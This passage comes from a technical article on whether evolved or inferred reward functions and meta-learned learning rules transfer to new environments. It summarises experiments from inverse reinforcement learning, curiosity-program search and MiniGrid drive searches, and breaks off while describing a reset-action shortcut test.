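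The theorem concerns only the best policy, but an evolved drive is useful because it helps a limited learner that might never find that policy. Ng and colleagues show that a well-chosen potential can greatly shorten learning. If somebody moved a wall, a potential fitted to the old route would still leave the best policy unchanged, but it could steer a new agent toward the blocked passage for a long time. The reward in Random ABC is also not a shaped task reward, because in the second episode it can favor C even though A is worth more, which changes the best behavior for that episode. The theorem helps explain why that reward still worked after the controls changed, but its benefit comes from the exploration it encourages.

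### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a transplant in which the dynamics changed much more. They got their rewards by applying inverse reinforcement learning to an expert's behavior, rather than from a search for fitness. As in any other transplant, they then froze each reward and used it to train a new policy in a changed world.

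Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, while the learner tries to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier contains the function

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ depends only on the state, and $h$ acts as a potential. The term $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping that comes from the training world, leaving $g$ as a reward that can be moved without that shaping. Fu and colleagues compared this with a version in which $g$ could also depend on the action.

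In the first experiment, the agent was a point that had to reach a goal in a small maze. The expert went around the left side of a wall, but in the test maze the only way was around the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each score is the true reward averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the researchers moved | Maze with the moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
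|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Inferred reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Inferred reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied policy, no new training | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. New agents trained on the reward that could depend on actions followed the old, blocked path and did no better than a copied policy. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown, but it still scored far below an ant trained on the true reward.

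Fu and colleagues also ran both versions on four standard tasks with no change between training and testing. There the state-only reward scored lower on all four, for example 892 against 1,840 on a running task called Half-Cheetah. A search that kept whichever reward scored best in the training environment would have picked the version that later failed in the maze.

Fu and colleagues also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior in one suitable world will produce the right behavior under all dynamics. A world is suitable, roughly, if any two states can be linked by a chain in which each pair of neighbors can be reached in one step from some common state. They also state the converse, that a reward that produces the right behavior under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Taken literally, the converse is too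 strong, because by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, a shaped reward that depends on the state the agent actually reaches also produces the right behavior under all dynamics. The example in Fu and colleagues' proof, a three-state world with two swapped actions, only rules out rewards that depend on the action.

Later experiments have been less kind to the method. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with a method of their own on similar tasks. They also retrained new agents in the original world, which separates the effect of a new learner from that of a new world. The scores appear to use a scale on which 1 matches the expert:

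| Task | Method | Original training | New agent, same world | New agent, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | Fu and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Point maze | Diwan and colleagues | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ant | Fu and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Ant | Diwan and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The older method's transfer score in the maze varied widely between runs (0.06 ± 0.64), so it probably worked in some and failed in others. Diwan and colleagues had an interest in their own method's success and may have tuned it more carefully than the older one. But the ant result is striking because the older method's reward worked very poorly for a new agent even when the world had not changed.

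Fu and colleagues describe a likely cause. When a reward and a policy train together, the reward only has to guide the current policy, and it can lose the signals that guided the policy earlier. An untrained policy then gets no useful guidance. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the reward on behavior from the previous 20 rounds. The rewards of Zheng and colleagues should have less of this problem, because every lifetime in their search began with a random policy.

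A reward can also transfer better than the policy trained alongside it. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) inferred rewards from ship routes in the Arctic. With one of the frozen rewards, a new agent reached goals it had not trained on in 59% of episodes, compared with 4% for the policy that had trained alongside that reward and 9% for a random policy. The best reward in the study depended only on the state and gave a success rate of 81%. But a frozen signal from GAIL, an imitation method that Fu and colleagues considered an unsuitable source of rewards, did about as well as most of the others, at 62%. The study attributes success mainly to the form of the reward function and to stable training.

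A state-only reward also has a goal built into it, so it cannot be expected to work when the goal changes. *ConTraIRL* (2026) tested rewards for four simulated robots on combinations of goals and dynamics that were absent from training. Its method, which represents the goal and the dynamics separately, reached 93% to 97% of the expert's score, while an earlier method, TraIRL, reached 50% to 57%. The two methods performed about equally when only the dynamics changed.

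### How much behavior reveals about a reward

In the corridor, the same behavior fits a reward for the goal and a reward for a button. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how large this ambiguity is. They consider an agent that acts partly at random but picks better actions more often, so an observer who watches long enough learns how strongly it prefers one action to another. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\lambda$ measure how random it is. Then for any function $v$ of the state whatsoever, the reward

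$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed behavior. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The behavior determines only $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. For a world with 16 states and 4 actions, that leaves 16 of the 64 numbers free, even with unlimited data.

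The formula contains the dynamics $T$, so a second world with different dynamics allows a different set of rewards, and the true reward must belong to both sets. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different worlds determine the reward up to an added constant. Two different discount factors can also be enough. The corridor and its swapped version pass their test for sufficient difference if the agent stays in cell 3 after reaching it. Intuitively, an agent that prefers R before the swap and L after it cannot be pressing either button for its own sake.

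*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result for experts who share a reward but face different dynamics, with an exception for environments that have features that change regardless of what the agent does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can design the worlds freely needs only a small number of them, growing logarithmically, to learn as much about the reward as behavior can reveal.

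These theorems do not apply exactly to evolved drives, because they assume an agent that already behaves as well as it can. An outer search scores agents over a whole lifetime of learning, so when two rewards have the same best policy, it can select the one that agents learn faster with. But it could not distinguish the two corridor rewards unless it tested agents in both corridors, because agents rewarded for pressing R would fail in one of them.

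Inferring human drives from human choices is harder still. The standard theorems assume that an agent discounts a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, while people seem to discount it more like $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ measures how impatient they are. With this kind of discounting, preferences can reverse over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 beforehand, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they don't exercise. The paper proves that the behavior of such agents generally does not contain enough information to identify even the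 correct optimal policy.

In practice, the benefit of using several worlds depends on which worlds they are. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random worlds, then measured how much new agents with those rewards lost in the worst of 1,000 unseen worlds. The loss was 0.182 when all demonstrations came from one world. It fell to 0.032 when the program cycled through ten worlds that each revealed something different, and to 0.029 when the program chose the most informative world each time. Nearly all the improvement came from using varied worlds. Choosing among them helped more when some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual, reducing the loss from 0.196 to 0.126.

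In the first comparison, a copied policy lost 0.151, less than the reward inferred from a single world. A reward fitted to a single world can therefore transfer worse than a copied policy. Villin and colleagues also prove that the possible loss in a new world has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new world but did not affect behavior in any training world, so more data from those worlds cannot reduce it.

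In an experiment with 100 mazes, their program often asked for demonstrations in mazes that few people would think to include, where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the open squares themselves.

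## Curiosity programs and learning rules: what varied training worlds add

The reward network from Random ABC needs the same kind of input it had in that room, so nobody could use it directly in a walking robot. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, avoided this limit by searching for short programs instead of network weights. They chose the programs in a small grid world, then used them to train agents that land spacecraft or walk on four legs.

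### Drives written as small programs

A program in their language is a graph of up to seven operations. It takes the agent's situation, its action and the next situation, and outputs an intrinsic reward. The operations include sums, distances, lists of recent inputs, and neural networks that start each life with random weights and learn as the agent acts. The experimenter freezes only the graph, so the networks in it can still learn about the agent's current world.

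The program's inputs have types but no fixed format. When a program calls for a network that reads the situation, the system builds one suited to the world's data, using different networks for images and for lists of joint angles. Either network turns its input into 32 numbers, which the rest of the program uses. A program can therefore move to a world without boxes without anyone having to decide what counts as a box there. But the language has no type for food or for another agent, so a program can respond to other agents only as part of the whole scene.

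Several existing human-designed curiosity methods can be written in this language, including random network distillation. In this method, a network with fixed random weights converts each situation into 32 numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the difference between their outputs. This difference is small in familiar situations, so the agent gets more reward for reaching new ones.

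### The search in the grid world

Alet and colleagues judged a program by counting how many different squares of a room an agent visited in 2,500 steps. The agent saw the room as an image and received no task reward.

They first discarded duplicate programs, which they detected by comparing programs' outputs on the same made-up data. They also discarded any program whose networks could meet their learning target while ignoring their input. About 52,000 programs remained, and they ran half of them. To decide which to try first, they predicted each program's score from how often it used each operation. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the actual scores, but in an earlier test this method had found 88% of the top 1% of programs by the halfway point. They also stopped any run that fell clearly behind the current leaders. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics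 processor. Only about 0.5% of the programs stood out.

The best program, FAST (Fast Action-Space Transition), has five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the situation that followed. The network also makes a prediction from the situation before the action, and the reward is the difference between the two predictions. Because the network learns from the agent's own choices, it gradually comes to imitate the agent's policy. The agent therefore gets the most reward by moving between situations in which it tends to act differently. An agent that spins in a corner probably gets little, since the network's prediction hardly changes from one step to the next. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of FAST.

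### From the grid to walking robots

Outside the grid world, an agent also has a task to do, so Alet and colleagues ran a second search for a way to combine the two rewards. They ran it in lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. With intrinsic reward $i$, task reward $r$, current step $t$ and length of life $T$, the winning formula was

$$\hat r = \frac{(1+i-t/T)\,i + (t/T)\,r}{1+i}$$

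For small $i$ this is close to $(1-t/T)\,i + (t/T)\,r$, so the agent's reward shifts from curiosity alone at the start of its lifetime to the task reward alone at the end.

They then tried the 2,000 best grid programs in lunar lander and in acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Lives lasted 37,500 steps in lunar lander and 50,000 in acrobot. Programs that had done significantly well in the grid also did well in each new task more than 90% of the time. Finally, they used the 16 best programs to train the four-legged ant and a one-legged hopper for 500,000 steps. The ranges below are each group's mean reward per episode, plus or minus one standard deviation.

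| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs from the grid search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published curiosity methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs matched methods that experts had designed, which is impressive for a search in one small room. It is harder to tell how much they helped, because the comparison has no ordinary task-only baseline. One of the weak baselines used an intrinsic reward of zero, but all the trials used the formula above, which reduces to $(t/T)\,r$ when $i=0$, so this agent got almost no task reward early in its lifetime. Lunar lander was also not entirely new, since the formula came from there, and every agent learned with the same algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization).

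Still, these drives carried over from a single training world, probably because a program of seven operations with such general inputs has little room to encode the peculiarities of a grid. Researchers can make a drive general by limiting what it can refer to or by varying the worlds used in the search. The best evidence on varying the worlds comes from learning rules.

### Learning rules trained on many worlds

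A drive determines what earns an agent reward, while a learning rule determines how the agent changes in response. Researchers can search for either one, freeze it and use it to train new agents, but they have tested learning rules in many more worlds than they have drives.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that produced a learning rule called Learned Policy Gradient. The rule is a recurrent network that processes a stretch of the agent's experience from last step to first. At each step it receives the task reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, how likely the agent was to take the action it took, and the agent's predictions, which are a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. It outputs how strongly to encourage or discourage that action and what the predictions should have been. Over the search, the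 predictions came to contain much the same information as an estimate of future reward, though nobody had programmed the network to compute one.

The rule never receives the agent's observations or the names of its actions, so it cannot learn to favor a particular square or button. Oh and colleagues also erased the rule's memory at the end of every episode. In preliminary experiments, this helped the rule generalize by making patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit. Zheng and colleagues' reward network needed memory that lasted across episodes to guide exploration, but it also used that memory to predict the swaps in value.

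The training set had 15 toy environments, five each of three kinds. In the first kind, objects in a grid stayed in the same places for a whole life. In the second, they moved every episode. The third had chains of choices in which the first choice determined a reward of 1 or −1 at the end. After about 10 billion steps, the rule beat a standard hand-designed algorithm, A2C, on most of these environments. Oh and colleagues then used it to train agents on 57 Atari games, and the agents beat human scores on 14. The rule did worse than A2C overall but better on a few games.

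The number of games with above-human scores rose quickly as the training set grew, and the chains helped especially. A chain looks nothing like a video game, but to solve it a rule must connect an early choice with a late reward, as it must in many games. This suggests that the kinds of problem in the training set matter more than how closely the set resembles the test.

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) support this point in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*. They trained a learning rule only on grid worlds, repeatedly choosing levels where it fell furthest short of a reference algorithm. The learned rule did significantly better on Atari than Learned Policy Gradient.

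Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, worked on a much larger scale. They trained one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. They then added both sets to the training games to produce Disco103. Since Disco103 had trained on ProcGen and DMLab-30, they compared the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that neither had trained on. They report that rules improved with more experience and with environments that were more numerous, varied and complex. Going from 57 to 103 environments changed their number, variety and difficulty together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much variety alone contributed.

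### The same games with a smaller learner

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested the frozen Disco103 with much smaller agents than those used in the search that produced it. For the Atari games, the agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, and they learned for 4 million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million in the original search. Gaspard also trained his own rule on 16 artificial games, in which neural networks with random weights determined what happened and what earned reward. The scores below are averages over five agents. DQN is a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and the untrained rule is Gaspard's rule before its search began.

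| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| Lunar lander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

The last four are Atari games that Disco103 had trained on, so for this rule they test a change of learner more than a change of world. Disco103 beat DQN on two of them, but the small agents it trained learned almost nothing on Breakout. The short training time may partly explain this. Still, having a game in the training set did not guarantee success with a different learner, and a drive evolved in many worlds but with one kind of agent could fail in the same way.

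Gaspard trained his own rule on varied artificial games of a single kind. On four artificial games that he had kept out of training, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On all six human-designed tasks, it did better than the untrained rule but worse than DQN. Every artificial game had four actions, lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, whereas an acrobot agent has to build up momentum long before its actions bring any benefit. Gaspard says that too narrow a range of problems, too little training or both could explain the shortfall. To separate the effect of variety from that of practice, he proposes comparing training on a fixed set of games with training on a constant supply of new ones for the same number of steps.

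These results probably make drives look more general than they are. Learning efficiently from reward is useful in nearly every world, but what is worth pursuing depends much more on the world. The agents in the maze with food and shelter needed opposite drives as the task changed, but they could have used the same learning rule. The method does carry over to drives. Researchers can vary the training set, keep the search the same, and measure how well the frozen result does elsewhere.

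### Selecting a reward in worlds with altered physics

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots only under standard physics, but judged each reward by how the robots then performed in 25 worlds with altered physics. In three tasks, they multiplied the robot's torso weight and the floor's friction by factors between 0.1 and 3. In the fourth, balancing a pole, they changed gravity instead of friction.

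Each reward was the task reward plus a weighted sum of the numbers describing the robot's state and action. An evolutionary search generated 60 sets of weights per generation for up to 100 generations. A robot trained with each set for 81,920 steps, and the set's fitness was the robot's average task reward in the 25 altered worlds. The final test used 100 new worlds from the same range. For comparison, one agent trained on the task reward under standard physics, and another trained directly in the altered worlds.

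| Task | Task reward, standard physics | Evolved reward, standard physics | Task reward, altered worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

The evolved reward raised the average score in all four tasks, but none of the gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest p-value was 0.0079, and the threshold was 0.00625. With five runs on each side, the ten results can be divided in only 252 ways, so this test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or 0.0079. Pole balancing and hopper reached that minimum, which means all five runs with the evolved reward must have beaten all five baseline runs, and the gains there missed significance because there were too few runs, not because the effect was weak.

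It is much less clear that the reward caused the improvement. Each generation of robots inherited the policy that had scored best in the altered worlds in the previous generation, so the search selected policies as well as rewards. Over 100 generations it could choose from 6,000 trained policies, some of which might cope with odd physics by luck. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same procedure with the task reward left unchanged. Transplanting the final reward to a robot with no inherited policy would be a further check.

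### What to hold out

The robots never trained in the 25 altered worlds, but the search used those worlds to choose the reward, so they are part of the reward's training world. The 100 test worlds are a check against a reward that suits only those 25, but they cannot show that the reward is general because they are new samples from the same range.

A stronger test changes a kind of factor that the search never varied. For example, if the search varied weight and friction, the test could change leg length or the learning algorithm. Usaratniwart and colleagues partly did this by raising the physical factors to 4.5, beyond the old limit of 3. Performance mostly held up when one factor exceeded that limit, but dropped sharply when both did.

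A held-out world also stops being a fair test once it has influenced a choice. Oh and colleagues picked their final version of Learned Policy Gradient by its performance on Breakout and Boxing, so strictly only 55 of the 57 Atari games were a test. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping three groups of worlds: one for training agents, one for choosing among rewards, and one that nobody looks at until the reward is final.

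### Accidents that differ and accidents that all worlds share

Suppose part of a reward exploits an accident found in a fraction $p$ of the training worlds. It adds $b$ to fitness in those worlds and costs $c$ in the others. A search that maximizes average fitness will keep it whenever

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose the extra reward for eating with both boxes open gained an agent 10 meals in worlds where boxes close slowly and lost it 30 where they close quickly. The search would drop the reward only if more than a quarter of the worlds had fast boxes. A few unusual worlds may therefore not be enough to remove an accidental reward, unless it does a lot of harm in them. A search could instead judge each reward by its worst world, which would give rare worlds more influence.

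Variety can also fail if the reward function can distinguish the worlds. A network with memory could detect how quickly boxes close and give the extra reward only where it helps. That might be a useful general rule or, as with the mapping from tasks to rewards, just a list of stored answers. Short programs and restricted inputs make such lists harder to build.

If every training world has the accident, $p$ is 1 and the penalty never appears. More worlds of the same kind do not help, just as more demonstrations from the same mazes could not reveal the parts of a reward that had no effect there. For example, all the worlds used to train Disco103 had a single learning agent. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066, but swapping trained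 and untrained partners to separate the two contributions showed that the Disco103 agent's own contribution had fallen by 0.119. In a cooking game, though, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained by a standard hand-designed method. A rule can thus depend on a feature shared by its training worlds in one task and work without it in another, and only a test that changes the feature can show which. The same applies to anything that every training world lacks, such as the reset action that made a searched drive fail in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026).

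## Searched drives in MiniGrid: a held-out task and an unforeseen shortcut

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Chase Metoyer tested a drive that passed a transplant to a new task but later failed once its agents had a reset action. Metoyer published the search settings and planned comparisons before the search had produced any results, which makes it hard to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

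The worlds come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors, balls and boxes. An agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens and closes doors) and "done", which has no effect in these tasks. It gets a task reward only when it succeeds. The reward is $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken and $T$ is the time limit.

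### Four needs and one step by hand

Each candidate drive has four needs, tied to four events: seeing a view that is new in this episode, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. A need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts each episode at 0.5. It grows by a refill rate $g$ at every step and falls by a relief $s$ when its event happens. Each need also has a weight $w$, so twelve numbers define a drive. With $e_t$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, a need changes in one step to

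$$h_{t+1} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ h_t + g - s\,e_t)\big)$$

which keeps it between 0 and 1. The total drive $V$ squares each need, multiplies the square by the need's weight, and adds up the four results. The intrinsic reward is the amount by which this total falls in one step, $V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$. The agent learns from this reward plus the task reward.

Suppose an agent starts an episode facing the key and picks it up on its first step, which also gives it a new view. Under the drive that the main search selected, the needs change like this:

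| Need | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | Before | After | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1385 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1580 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The view need, for example, would fall to 0.5 + 0.0039 − 0.928, which is below zero, so it stops at 0. It contributes 0.554 × (0.5² − 0²) = 0.1385 to the reward. The total drive falls from 0.6395 to 0.3430, and the agent receives the difference, 0.2965, as its reward.

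A second pickup in the same episode earns no reward, because the pickup need is empty and never refills. Drops and toggles work the same way, so the drive rewards only the first of each, with about 0.16 for the first pickup, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first toggle. Only the view need refills. If the agent sees nothing new for 50 steps, it loses about 0.02 in total, which it gets back at the next new view.

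### Two searches over the same twelve numbers

Metoyer searched on two training tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and then pick up a box in the next room. The agent can carry only one object at a time (*Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so it must drop the key before picking up the box.

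One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the best ones. It ran for 12 generations of 10 candidates. The other search drew 120 candidates at random. For each candidate, three PPO agents trained from scratch on each task, for about two million steps per agent, which made 1,440 runs. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each search with ten new agents per task. This added 120 runs, and all 1,560 cost about $22 in rented computing.

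A drive's fitness was the average "area" over both tasks. The area is the agent's success rate averaged over its whole training, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same skill late.

The random search was competitive. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that four yes-or-no choices matter most: positive weights on pickup and toggle, and no refill on either. A random draw gets each choice right half the time, so about one candidate in sixteen gets all four right, which is seven or eight out of 120.

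### Search scores on fresh seeds

When retested, all three CMA-ES finalists did worse, by 0.096 to 0.179, while the random-search finalists did better, by 0.022 to 0.108. For each method, the drive that did best on the retest became the winner. The last column below averages the winners' results on the two training tasks in the final evaluation, which used 20 more agents per task.

| Drive | Search, 3 agents per task | Retest, 10 agents per task | Final evaluation, 20 agents per task |
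|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random-search winner | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The CMA-ES drive looked clearly better during the search, slightly worse in the retest, and about equal in the end.

A fall like this is common when someone keeps the best of many noisy scores, since the top score usually belongs to a candidate that was both good and lucky. Statisticians call it the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for programs that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of $K$ candidates looks better than it is by an average of

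$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16). If 120 drives were all equally good and their scores had a spread of 0.05, the best would overstate its quality by about 0.13.

The formula may also explain why scores fell more for the CMA-ES finalists. Later generations of CMA-ES contain many similar, fairly good drives, so much of the difference between their scores is luck, whereas random candidates range from useless to good and differ mostly in real quality. This can explain a smaller fall for the random-search finalists, but not a rise. Metoyer points out that the retest used different random seeds, which set the layouts and other chance events in a run, and that these may have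 been easier for some drives than for others.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend choosing settings on one group of seeds and testing them on another. The same rule matters for transplants. If a drive scores lower in a new world than it did in the search, some of the drop may come from lucky seeds in the search rather than from the new world.

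### The held-out task

The new task, KeyCorridorS3R2, has several rooms, with a ball behind a locked door and the key in another room. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page notes that the agent has to explore to find the key because its instructions don't give the key's location. The agent must open the door of the key's room, take the key, unlock the locked door, drop the key and pick up the ball.

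Metoyer chose this task by a fixed rule. The task had to be neither too easy nor too hard for agents with no intrinsic reward or with an ordinary novelty bonus, meaning their best average area had to be between 0.05 and 0.85. Only this task qualified out of four candidates, and it did so narrowly, at 0.053.

The final evaluation also included the "satiation" reward that Metoyer (2026) designed by hand for an earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving*. It has the same general form but only three needs, for new views, grasping and opening, all of which refill. On KeyCorridor tasks it uses task-specific definitions: only picking up a key counts as grasping, and only opening the door that was locked at the start counts as opening. The table gives the mean area for 20 new agents, with the number that solved the task in brackets. An agent solved a task if it succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over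 roughly the last tenth of training.

| Intrinsic reward | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES drive | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random-search drive | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Satiation reward | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

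The CMA-ES drive helped on the new task. Agents with no intrinsic reward almost never reached the ball, while agents with the drive reached it in a large share of episodes, though only 4 of the 20 agents reached it reliably. The drive closed about 59% of the gap between the task-only baseline and the satiation reward, whose agents all solved the task.

The two searched drives were statistically indistinguishable on both training tasks. The random-search drive was 0.031 ahead on DoorKey and the CMA-ES drive was 0.055 ahead on UnlockPickup, and neither gap supported the prediction that the CMA-ES drive would do better. On the held-out task, the CMA-ES drive was 0.159 ahead (p = 0.00015). The training scores gave no reliable basis for predicting this gap. This does not show that CMA-ES is the better search method, because the comparison involves only one drive from each method.

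The two drives had been rewarding different things. The random-search drive gives about 0.10 for the first toggle, much like the CMA-ES drive, but only about 0.01 for the first pickup, and it slightly penalizes drops. This hardly matters on the training tasks, where the door is locked. An agent there needs the key before it can earn the toggle reward by opening the door, so that reward reinforces the whole sequence. In KeyCorridor, an agent can earn the toggle reward by opening an ordinary door. After that, the random-search drive rewards little besides new views, while the CMA-ES drive still gives 0.16 for picking up the key and 0.24 for dropping it.

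This is probably why the drives separated, but the saved records do not include door events to confirm it. Metoyer proposes a similar explanation for the satiation reward's lead. The CMA-ES drive can use up its toggle reward on a door that hardly matters, whereas the satiation reward comes only when the locked door opens, and the need keeps refilling until then. Because the two rewards differ in both the events they reward and the refill, the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more. Giving the CMA-ES drive the same special events, without any refill, would help separate the two effects.

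The satiation reward succeeded on KeyCorridor, but on UnlockPickup, where it used generic events, only one agent in 20 solved the task. It doesn't reward dropping the key, which UnlockPickup requires. But KeyCorridor also requires a drop, so the missing reward can't fully explain the poor result.

### A general drive or a shared quirk

A drive to pick up, drop and toggle something once per episode could be useful in many worlds. It encourages an agent to try out what it can do with the objects around it, then stops rewarding those actions before the agent can spend the whole episode repeating them. KeyCorridor was also a real change from the training tasks, with a hidden key and extra doors.

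But all three tasks involve fetching a key and opening a locked door, and the drive rewards almost exactly those steps. The puzzles are designed so that the key is the first thing worth picking up, which would not be true in most environments. If a useless ball were next to the agent at the start, the drive would give a reward of 0.16 for picking up the ball and nothing for picking up the key later. The toggle reward probably already has this problem in KeyCorridor, which is consistent with the drive's modest success rate there.

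Metoyer's earlier experiments with the satiation reward also suggest that it works mainly by rewarding particular steps in the task. On DoorKey, agents whose needs refilled took a median of 311,832 steps to first solve the task, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never refilled. Refilling brought no measurable gain in speed, so Metoyer attributes the reward's speed to one-time bonuses for the key and the door. In a separate comparison, a version that rewarded only new views did worse than an ordinary novelty bonus, with an area of at most 0.387 against 0.702.

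The drop reward is harder to interpret because it is the largest in the CMA-ES drive, yet DoorKey doesn't require dropping anything. An agent there can drop the key once the door is open and gain 0.24 with one extra step. Among the random candidates in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, those with a positive drop weight did worse on average than those with a negative one (0.105 against 0.171). CMA-ES samples later candidates near the best early ones, so a feature of those early candidates can persist whether or not it helps. The large drop reward could have persisted this way without helping in DoorKey, then happened to be useful in KeyCorridor.

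The transfer is therefore evidence about MiniGrid tasks with a key and a locked door, but only weak evidence for anything broader. The held-out task shares features with the training tasks, and a single task can't show which of them the drive depends on. A task with decoy objects would test the pickup reward, and one with no key would test whether the drive helps outside this kind of puzzle. Metoyer recommends putting several doors and distracting objects in the training tasks too, so that the search can reject drives that go wrong there.

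### A free reset

For the last test, Metoyer trained new agents on DoorKey, one of the tasks the drive had come from, and changed the idle "done" action so that it set all four needs to zero. The room and the task were otherwise the same, and using the action carried no penalty.

The intrinsic rewards of an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, $V(h_0) - V(h_T)$, because the intermediate terms cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping.

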